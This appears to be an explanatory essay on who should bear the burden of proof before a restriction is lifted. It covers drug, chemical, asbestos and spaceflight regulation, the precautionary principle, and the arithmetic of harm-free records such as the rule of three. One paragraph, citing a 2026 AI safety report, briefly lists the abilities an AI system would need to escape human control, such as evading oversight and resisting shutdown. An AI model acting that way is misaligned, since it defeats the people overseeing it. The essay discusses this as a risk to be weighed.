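# Burden of proof and whether an absence of observed harm should lift a restriction

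## What it means to demand proof of safety or proof of harm

Governments, companies and professional bodies sometimes restrict a technology because they fear a harm that nobody has yet observed. If the technology then goes into limited use and the harm does not appear, someone has to decide whether to keep the restriction. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text. It had held that version back for nine months for fear that people would use it to produce material such as fake news (Synced, 2019). OpenAI listed among its findings that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

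Someone who thought the fear exaggerated will take a finding like that as confirmation, while someone who shared the fear will answer that nine months is a short time and that propagandists do not announce their methods. They disagree partly about how much anyone can learn from the absence of observed harm, and partly about what should happen while the evidence remains inconclusive. More facts about GPT-2 would not settle the second question.

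### The vocabulary of proof

A restriction is a ban, limit, pause or approval requirement imposed on a technology because of a feared harm. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence about that harm and to persuade the decision-maker. The term comes from the courts, where these are two separate duties. A party meets the duty to produce by offering enough evidence for the court to consider the question. This duty can pass between the parties during a trial, while the duty to persuade stays with one party throughout.

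The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because it determines the outcome if nobody proves anything. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* gives the simplest case, in which a plaintiff who has to show that an event occurred loses if the court hears no evidence of it, while a defendant with the burden loses unless there is evidence that the event did not occur. In Schaffer v. Weast, a dispute over the special education that a school offered a child, the US Supreme Court had to decide who bore the burden because the statute did not say. It began from the ordinary rule that plaintiffs "bear the risk of failing to prove their claims" (JURIST, *Special education burden of proof ruling*, 2005). Applied to technology, that rule favours whatever is already in place, because the burden falls on whoever wants a change, whether that is a ministry seeking a new ban or a company seeking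 the removal of an old one.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a party to meet its burden. Civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which has no official number, though people often put it around 90%. A company that must show its product is safe on the civil standard has a much easier task than one that must show it beyond reasonable doubt, though both bear the burden of proof. Arguments about who has to prove something are often actually about the standard.

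A harm-free record is a stated amount of use or testing in which nobody observed the feared harm. That amount is the exposure, measured in the trials, hours, miles or person-years in which the harm could have occurred. "No accidents so far" is a harm-free record only if it comes with the amount of use it covers. A year that a driverless car spends parked in a garage adds no exposure, because the car is not being driven.

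### Two regimes and two mistakes

A precautionary regime restricts a technology until its proponents show that it is safe enough, while a harm-triggered regime allows it, or lifts an existing restriction, unless somebody shows harm. One legal system can contain both. In the European Union, according to *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, companies need approval before they sell drugs, pesticides or food additives, and the authorities treat such substances as hazardous until the companies prove otherwise. Where no approval procedure exists, individuals, consumer associations or public authorities may have to demonstrate the risk.

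The usual case for the precautionary regime rests on who profits from a technology and who knows most about it. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* recounts that, in the regime's original setting, shifting the burden meant that those who profit from a new technology should demonstrate the absence of harm, so that the people it might injure don't have to prove it caused harm. The case for the harm-triggered regime is that anyone can imagine a harm, so a government that acts on imagined harms has no obvious limit on what it restricts.

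*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements of the view that restrictions should wait for evidence of harm, drawn from a 2024 dispute over a California AI safety bill and the wider debate around it. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

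Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar for evidence can prevent the evidence from ever arriving, because it also delays rules that would make companies disclose what they know. This seems right, but it supports rules that gather information much more than it supports a ban. A precautionary ban can also block the evidence needed to lift it, because if nobody may use the technology, its proponents can never assemble a safety record.

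Whichever regime applies, the decision-maker can lift a needed restriction too soon or keep an unneeded one too long. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* accepts the view that burden-of-proof rules have no value of their own and serve only to put more weight on avoiding some errors than others.

How common is each mistake? Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, went looking for restrictions that had turned out to be unnecessary. They found 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, and accepted four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. About a third of the 88 involved real risks. In roughly another third the science was unresolved, and the critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. (Most of the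 remainder were alarms on which no government had acted, or cases where the critics had defined the risk too narrowly.)

Hansen and Tickner's count is useful evidence against the idea that regulators constantly ban harmless things, but the result depends partly on how they define a mistake. They call a restriction mistaken only if later science gives at least "high confidence", 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. This definition puts the burden of proof on the claim that the activity was safe, so a restriction can last for decades, at any cost, without being counted as mistaken if scientists never resolve the question.

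In 1978, the economist Talbot Page proposed that regulators balance the risk of restricting something safe against the risk of allowing something harmful, instead of trying to avoid only one of these mistakes. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, his method requires knowing how bad each mistake would be and how likely it is. A record without observed harm is relevant to estimating those likelihoods.

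### When silence counts as evidence

Absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence, contrary to the literal meaning of the familiar saying. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) uses the example of a cabin in the snow. A bear would probably have left tracks, so if someone looks and finds none, a visit from a bear is less likely than it seemed before. The inference requires only that the person actually looked and that tracks are more likely if a bear came than if it did not. It fails if a friend in the cabin covers up bear tracks whenever they appear, because the snow would then look the same whether or not a bear had come.

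Stephens applies the same test to medicine. If nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that the drug has none. If people have looked, the lack of reports is evidence, though the principle alone doesn't determine how strong it is. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reach the compatible conclusion that the standard textbook examples of the "fallacy" of arguing from ignorance are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

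How strongly an absence of observed harm suggests safety depends on how likely that absence would be if the technology were dangerous. Suppose a well-informed person thinks a technology is 20% likely to be dangerous. This probability, held before seeing new evidence, is called the prior, and the updated probability afterward is called the posterior. Imagine 100 such technologies, 20 dangerous and 80 safe, and assume the safe ones never show the harm.

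Suppose also that a dangerous technology would have shown no harm so far 90% of the time, perhaps because few people have used it. Then 18 of the 20 dangerous technologies have shown no harm, along with all 80 safe ones. The posterior probability that a technology with no observed harm is dangerous is therefore 18/98, or about 18%, barely below the prior of 20%. If a dangerous technology would have shown no harm only 10% of the time, 2 of the 82 technologies with no observed harm are dangerous, and the posterior is about 2%.

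With *p* for the prior and *s* for the chance of silence if the technology is dangerous, the rule is:

posterior = *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

The same rule gives these posteriors for other starting points:

| Prior probability of danger | Posterior if *s* = 90% | Posterior if *s* = 50% | Posterior if *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

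Two people who start at 5% and 50% can agree completely about the record, take it as strong evidence, and still end at 0.5% and 9%. Arguing about *s* may be more productive than arguing about the prior, since *s* depends on how much use there was, who was watching, and how long the harm takes to show, all of which they can investigate.

The rule above assumes that monitoring never reports harm from a safe technology, but real monitoring produces false alarms. If a safe technology would appear to cause harm 10% of the time, then in the case where *s* is 90%, an absence of observed harm is equally likely whether the technology is safe or harmful. The posterior therefore stays at 20%.

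The calculation doesn't determine whether an 18% or 2% probability of danger is low enough. A harm-triggered regime that restricts a technology only if danger is more likely than not would leave it unrestricted at 20%, 18% and 2%, so the record would make no difference. A precautionary regime that requires the probability of danger to be below 5% would keep the restriction after the weak record (18%) and lift it after the strong one (2%).

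No evidence can ever lift a restriction if its supporters treat both harm and the absence of harm as reasons to keep it. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* quotes Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testifying to a congressional hearing in February 1942, before the internment of Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". A lack of sabotage can in principle be evidence of danger, if a patient conspirator is more likely to commit none than an innocent person. But then an early act of sabotage would have to count as reassurance, and it is hard to believe that Warren would have taken it that way.

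Brewer criticizes the probabilistic account in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, noting that geologists who study the deep past argue from missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. Brewer thinks such arguments are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The view Brewer attacks counts absence as evidence only when finding evidence was highly expected. Stephens's condition is less strict, since it treats absence as weak evidence even when the past is poorly preserved. For someone deciding about a restriction, Brewer's proposal is perhaps best taken as a reason to check the monitoring, and would be a poor reason to lift the restriction.

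### Harms that leave a clean record

Rare, delayed and capability-dependent harms all push *s* towards 100%, so a dangerous technology and a safe one produce nearly the same record. The three kinds of harm differ in what it would take to distinguish the dangerous technology from the safe one.

A rare harm can go unobserved because there has been too little exposure to reveal it. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the disaster on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-25 chance of destruction on every flight would survive nine flights about 69% of the time. More flights would eventually have exposed a risk of that size, but only through the loss of a shuttle.

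Wider use provides less evidence about delayed harms. Hansen and Tickner report that reviews of mobile phones in the 2000s mostly concluded that phones were probably not a health hazard over less than ten years of use, but that many of the reviewers still advised caution because chronic diseases can have a long latency, the time between exposure and visible harm. If a tumour takes fifteen years to appear, a billion people using a phone for five years will reveal almost nothing about it. Detecting it requires longer observation or an earlier sign of the disease.

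A capability-dependent harm becomes possible only when the technology gains new abilities, not through longer or wider use of the present version. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that an AI system escapes human control. To do so, the system would need a combination of abilities, including evading oversight, working alone for long periods and surviving attempts to shut it down. The report judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked that combination, but noted that the length of task an AI agent could carry out alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a system lacks the means to cause a harm, *s* is 100% and the posterior for its successors equals the prior, however many millions of people have used it safely.

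Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Decision-makers cannot escape this dilemma, but they can work through it in a sensible order. They should settle who carries the burden of proof, and to what standard, before anyone looks at the safety record, because people who have seen the record will be tempted to choose the standard that suits them. The next step is to calculate what rate of harm the exposure could have revealed, and then to look for other reasons why nobody saw any, such as poor monitoring or the protective effect of the restriction itself. Even a record that passes these checks may describe a weaker version than the one awaiting release, so decision-makers need to check separately whether it is relevant. They can then weigh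 what would be lost by waiting against the harm of lifting the restriction too soon and, if they favor lifting, decide which parts go first and what would bring them back.

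## Choosing who must prove what, and to what standard

Legislatures and courts have already assigned the burden of proof for many technologies, and their choices vary far more than the labels "precautionary" and "harm-triggered" suggest. The table lists seven American and European regimes, roughly from most to least demanding of a technology's proponents. The last column shows what would change each default.

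| Regime | Who must prove what | Standard of proof | What changes the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval since 1962 | The company must show that the drug is safe and that it works | Adequate safety tests, and "substantial evidence" of effect from controlled trials | Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| EU authorisation of the most hazardous listed chemicals | The company must show that it controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists | The European Commission's judgement of the company's case | Authorisation, with a date for review |
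| US drug approval, 1938 to 1962 | The company must submit evidence of safety | Adequate tests | Sixty days without an objection from the FDA |
| US workplace exposure limits since 1980 | The regulator must show a significant risk at current exposure | More likely than not | A new limit |
| US chemicals already on sale, since 2016 | The regulator must show an unreasonable risk, leaving cost aside | Substantial evidence | A rule that survives in court |
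| US chemicals already on sale, 1976 to 2016 | The regulator must show an unreasonable risk and that no milder measure would do | Substantial evidence | A rule that survives in court |
| US passenger safety in commercial spaceflight | The regulator must point to a death, serious injury or near miss | The event has happened | The event, or 1 January 2028 |

### Approval before sale

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a medicine, and more than a hundred people died. No law had required the company to test it. The following year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety to the FDA before they sold a new drug. A company could begin selling if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, a period the FDA could extend. The public therefore bore the consequences if the FDA was slow or inattentive.

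That default mattered when Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in September 1960. Germans had been taking the drug for almost three years, and nobody had connected it with birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the review period started again. She was still asking for data in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe malformations in newborns. Congress changed the default in 1962, so that a company must show that a drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

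This regime lets companies collect the evidence needed to lift the restriction, which an outright ban would not. They may give an unapproved drug to a limited number of people in observed trials, and the results become the drug's safety record. The drawback is that patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to be good. The 1962 law also required companies to supply evidence of effectiveness for drugs that had gone on sale since 1938, and the FDA removed hundreds of products that failed.

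The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes it as placing the burden of proof on manufacturers and suppliers, who must show the European Chemicals Agency how people can use their substances safely. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it before selling it. For the most hazardous listed substances, the company also needs an authorisation, which comes up for review after a fixed period. But REACH also has a harm-triggered part, under which authorities that want to restrict a substance outside the authorisation list generally have to make the case that it poses an unacceptable risk.

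### When the regulator must prove harm

American workplace law puts the burden of proof on the government. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. OSHA did not estimate how many workers the lower limit would save. It reasoned that nobody had identified a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

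The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980, in Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute. Four of the justices in the majority wrote that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. They said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. Four dissenters objected that this would leave workers at risk while the medical evidence was uncertain. OSHA then estimated the number of deaths and issued the same limit of one part per million in 1987.

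The benzene standard sets both a size of risk and a degree of confidence, so it can block action on a serious but uncertain risk. Suppose scientists see a 20% chance that a chemical kills one exposed worker in a hundred and an 80% chance that it kills nobody. A worker's overall chance of death is one in 500, twice the risk the justices thought a reasonable person might act on. But a regulator who had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not would fail, because the chemical is probably harmless. The four justices softened this requirement by letting OSHA make cautious assumptions when it interpreted its data, which takes part of the burden off the agency without changing the standard's wording.

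A similar dispute is under way over new chemicals. In March 2026, Richard Engler told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition that the law leaves unclear how certain the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must be when it decides whether a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk or is "not likely to" do so (*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler*, 2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would add a test that the risk is more likely than not to occur. The chemical with a 20% chance of being deadly would plausibly count as one that "may present" a risk, but its risk would not meet the draft's test.

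The Toxic Substances Control Act, which that draft would amend, dates from 1976. Under the act, new chemicals had to go through EPA review, while tens of thousands of existing ones stayed on the market without any safety testing (Rothschild 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). The EPA could restrict an existing chemical only by finding that it posed an "unreasonable risk". It also needed enough evidence to make findings about risk or exposure before it could order a company to run tests.

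The EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Doctors had seen signs of cancer among asbestos workers since the 1930s, and by the 1960s scientists broadly agreed that asbestos was the cause. After ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 that banned almost all uses in stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

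In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos is toxic but sent the EPA's asbestos ban back to the agency. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The judges took this to mean that an agency seeking a ban must show that each milder measure, such as labels or stricter workplace controls, would be inadequate. The EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The judges wrote that showing a ban would reduce harm was not enough, because banning almost any product would make the world safer.

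The EPA had also counted only the lives saved up to the year 2000 and treated any saved later as an unquantified extra benefit. Asbestos diseases take a long time to develop, so this left out much of the benefit. The judges pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the EPA's calculation stopped. They refused to let the agency use such a large unquantified benefit to outweigh the costs it had counted.

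Environmental groups and some EPA officials concluded that nobody could meet such a burden. Rothschild, drawing on the agency's internal records, disagrees. EPA officials had ignored risks to the general population, left out known diseases and assumed that protective equipment would work, against the judgement of many of their own experts. They then declined to put a monetary value on the deaths they did count. Rothschild argues that a full count would have justified the ban, and attributes much of the ten-year delay to the White House budget office. The argument is persuasive about asbestos, where the evidence was unusually good. The burden still had a lasting effect. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the Act for the next 25 years.

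France banned asbestos in 1997 under rules that required less of the government. The ban allowed temporary exemptions where no safer substitute existed, and France reviewed them every year. Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and lost. According to the OECD, the WTO's appeal judges confirmed that a country may act against a serious health risk based on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources. Another government with much the same evidence could not keep its asbestos ban in place.

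Congress amended the American law in 2016. The EPA may now consider cost only when it chooses how to address a risk, not when it decides whether the risk is unreasonable. Congress also removed the words "least burdensome". In exchange, a federal finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk can now override state restrictions on it. Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain because officials who want to find no risk can still do so by leaving out groups of people or routes of exposure.

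The amended law has had mixed results in court. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos still in use. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), a party to the case, a government lawyer told the judges that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges to the ban in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the challengers had shown a right to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had met its burden.

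Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule prohibited 40 of 53 uses and allowed the rest under strict controls. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court also threw out the finding of unreasonable risk behind the rule. The EPA therefore has to justify the restriction again from the beginning.

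### Rules that wait for an accident

For commercial spaceflight, Congress has restricted the regulator instead of the technology. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most rules to protect people on board private spacecraft. Congress called this a learning period, meant to give a young industry time to develop. Companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the spacecraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* explains.

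The FAA may act sooner against a design feature or operating practice that has caused a death or serious injury, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of either. The last condition is valuable because it lets the FAA respond to a near miss. But each exception covers only the feature or practice involved, so the FAA can't use it to write general rules for a hazard that has not yet caused serious harm or a near miss.

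The learning period was originally due to end in 2012. Congress has extended it several times, and it now ends on 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial mission, although a 2014 test flight killed one pilot and injured another. In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. An industry committee answered in April 2025 that it saw no urgent need for one.

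Neither side can show that it is right, because the FAA's published indicators of readiness have no measurable metrics, as the agency acknowledges. Congress set an end date without specifying what anyone had to demonstrate by then, and it has moved the date instead of specifying this. Some people in the industry worry that the period could end with a fatal accident and hastily written rules.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

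Governments that restrict a technology before any harm appears often invoke the precautionary principle, which began in German air pollution law in the 1970s. People who cite it may mean quite different texts.

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applegate (2002) points out in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* that this leaves open who must prove what.

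The Wingspread Statement, which came from a meeting of 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists in Wisconsin in January 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, without requiring that the damage be serious or the measures cost-effective. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity but gives no standard of proof, so a proponent cannot tell from the text whether ten years of safe use is enough.

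The European Commission's Communication of 2000 is more useful for deciding when a restriction should end. The Commission said precautionary measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones, and that officials should first examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials should also review the measures as new data arrived and decide who should produce the missing evidence. A measure could stay in place while the evidence remained incomplete and the risk too high to impose on society. The Commission thought authorities could shift the burden of proof to a producer in particular cases, but declined to make this a general rule.

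*The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that most experts agree with the Commission on that point. The strictest reading it describes is that uncertainty requires regulation until someone proves there is no hazard.

MacLeod argues in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* that how strictly a government restricts something and who has to prove its safety are separate choices, so a reversed burden of proof is not the most extreme form of restriction. The regimes above support this. The government carried the burden of proof for the American asbestos ban of 1989, even though the ban was nearly total. Registration under REACH puts the burden on companies but leaves most substances on sale.

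### Provisional restrictions in trade law

The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health has a harm-triggered rule as its default. Under Article 2.2, a member may not maintain a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence, and Article 5.1 requires it to base the restriction on a risk assessment. As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a member restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, based on the information it has. The member must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the restriction within a reasonable period.

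Japan required separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain imported fruits, in case a pest treatment that worked on one variety failed on another. In 1999 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, partly because it had not reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time. They did not say how long that is. Under this rule, a government can lose its restriction by failing to investigate, even if nobody proves the product safe.

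The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Union had stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998, and that six member states kept bans on crops that the EU's own scientific committees had found safe. The six governments replied that the science was not convincing and needed more work. Vecchione recounts in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* that the WTO panel rejected this argument in 2006 because it found no crop with too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment.

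This looks like a paradox to Vecchione, because a government has to supply legal proof that scientific proof is lacking. Vecchione noted in 2012 that no government had yet won a WTO case by invoking precaution. Still, not every remaining doubt means that the evidence is insufficient. Scientists can almost always name another study worth doing, so a restriction that lasted as long as someone had doubts would never end. New evidence can, however, change the answer to the panel's question, which is whether there is enough evidence to assess the risk at all.

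### Objections to demanding proof of safety

Critics of precautionary regimes often say that nobody can prove a technology safe, because that would mean proving a negative. This is a good objection to a law that requires certainty, but it has little force against a lower standard. Norway's Gene Technology Act, as the OECD summarises it, permits the release of a modified organism only when there is no risk of adverse effects, which no amount of testing could establish. The FDA, however, approves drugs with known side effects, and American rules on food additives require a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. A regulator could equally require a company to show, with 95% confidence, that a device fails less than once in a million hours. The company might find the test expensive, but it would know what it had to do to pass.

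In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the more troubling objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because restrictions create risks too. He argues that the principle seems to give clear advice only to people who consider just some of the risks. When Japan shut down most of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, it imported fossil fuels to replace them, which raised energy prices and emissions. The judges in the 1991 asbestos case had a similar worry, because the EPA had declined to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, although some were known carcinogens.

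The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the contradiction comes from leaving the principle vague. A usable version has to specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what measure follows. Steel also requires consistency, meaning that the version that justifies a measure must not also rule it out. Among the measures that pass, decision-makers should prefer the one that costs least. Steel calls these two requirements together proportionality.

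A rule against any material that might conceivably cause cancer forbids asbestos, but it also forbids every substitute. A rule against materials shown to cause cancer at the doses workers breathe forbids asbestos and allows a substitute against which there is only weak evidence. Steel's test therefore gives decision-makers a reason to raise the standard of evidence until the rule no longer forbids every option. The test helps less when there is equally good evidence of grave harm on both sides, because somebody then has to compare the sizes of the two harms, which is roughly what Sunstein wanted.

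The transhumanist philosopher Max More would reverse the default. His proactionary principle treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. That person must account for the restriction's drawbacks and the opportunities it would close off, relying on the available science instead of popular fears. Much of this is compatible with the Commission's Communication, which also calls for proportionate measures and an account of their drawbacks. The two disagree mainly about which side should lose when the evidence is poor.

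The American regimes suggest when More's default works. Space tourists choose the risk and know that the government has not checked the spacecraft, and a failure would be obvious. Most asbestos workers had no such choice, and their illnesses appeared decades later, after many thousands more people had breathed the fibres. Putting the burden on the regulator is reasonable where harm shows quickly and falls mainly on people who accepted the risk. It is much harder to defend where the harm is slow to appear or irreversible, or where the company holds most of the evidence and would lose by sharing it.

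### Questions to answer before imposing a restriction

Applegate observes that a measure adopted under uncertainty is necessarily tentative, so someone must produce new information and someone must review the measure. Guidance from the Dutch infrastructure ministry, which the OECD describes, allows the government to scale rules down if objective research shows that the danger is smaller than expected. Legislators can make that review much easier for their successors by answering the following questions in the text of the restriction.

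1. Which harm is the restriction meant to prevent, and how likely or severe would it have to be to justify keeping the restriction? Ten years without an explosion say nothing about cancer.
2. Who must produce the evidence, and who pays for it? The regulator may need the power to order tests or commission its own, since the company has an interest in the answer.
3. How confident must the decision-maker be? A number is best, and where no number is possible, an example of evidence that would be enough is better than a word like "adequate".
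4. What limited use may continue, and who will monitor it?
5. What happens if the regulator misses a deadline? Under the drug law of 1938 the product went on sale, and under the law of 1962 it stayed off the market.
6. Who has to justify an exemption? The EPA defended its asbestos ban partly by pointing to a waiver for products without substitutes, but the judges noticed that companies would have to prove they deserved one.
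7. Does the restriction lapse on its review date or continue? If it lapses, its supporters must make their case again, and if it continues, the burden falls on those who want it gone.
8. Which findings would lead to a partial relaxation, and which would bring the full restriction back?

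## Calculating what a record without harm shows

A company that has to show, with 95% confidence, that its device fails less than once in a million hours can do so by running its devices for three million hours without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to surgical operations, flights or miles of driving.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial of a technology has the same probability *p* of causing the harm, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the odds of another. A single trial passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the chance of silence, *s*, for a technology whose danger is exactly *p*. To find the largest danger that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

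(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true probability of harm were higher than 3/*n*, at least one harm would appear in *n* cases more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper confidence bound, and doctors know it as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths.

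| Trials without harm | 95% upper bound on the risk per trial | Chance that a one-in-10,000 harm would have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | Practically none |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | Practically none |

The 95% means that if the risk were above 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. It is not the probability that the risk is below 3/*n*, which can't be calculated without a prior.

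Other confidence levels change only the numerator, which is 0.7 for 50%, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. If the harm occurs once, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same claim takes nearly 60% more exposure.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's own example, the contrast agents that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If 167 patients were given the old agent, there would be about a 78% chance that none of them had a reaction. Showing that the new agent is no worse would require about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

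### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers apply the same reasoning to much smaller risks. Aviation authorities want critical systems on airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

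Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should believe about a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, so the chance of surviving for a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). An observer who knows nothing about λ starts with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then multiplies this prior by e^(−λ*t*₀), the chance of the clean run at each rate, which leaves low rates more plausible than high ones. Averaging the chance of future survival over the updated rates gives:

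chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another billion is about one in a million. Raising that chance to one half would require a billion hours of failure-free operation first, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

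Under the same flat prior, a billion hours without a failure give only a 63% probability that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours. The rule of three requires three billion hours because it uses a higher confidence level, 95%.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, since people usually know something about who wrote a program and how. They therefore also calculate what an observer must have believed before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one example, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. That observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, which raised it by four percentage points.

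A developer's past successes give only limited assurance about its next system. If a company's methods have worked ten times out of ten, and the observer knows nothing else about them, the chance that they work the next time is 11/12. (After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).) The next system therefore has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target, even assuming it resembles the earlier ten.

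In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA reached the same conclusion without using priors. They considered the ordinary way to measure a product's lifetime, which is to run several copies until some fail. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has an average time to failure of ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli calculate that reliably distinguishing such a system from one that fails ten times as often takes three failures, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

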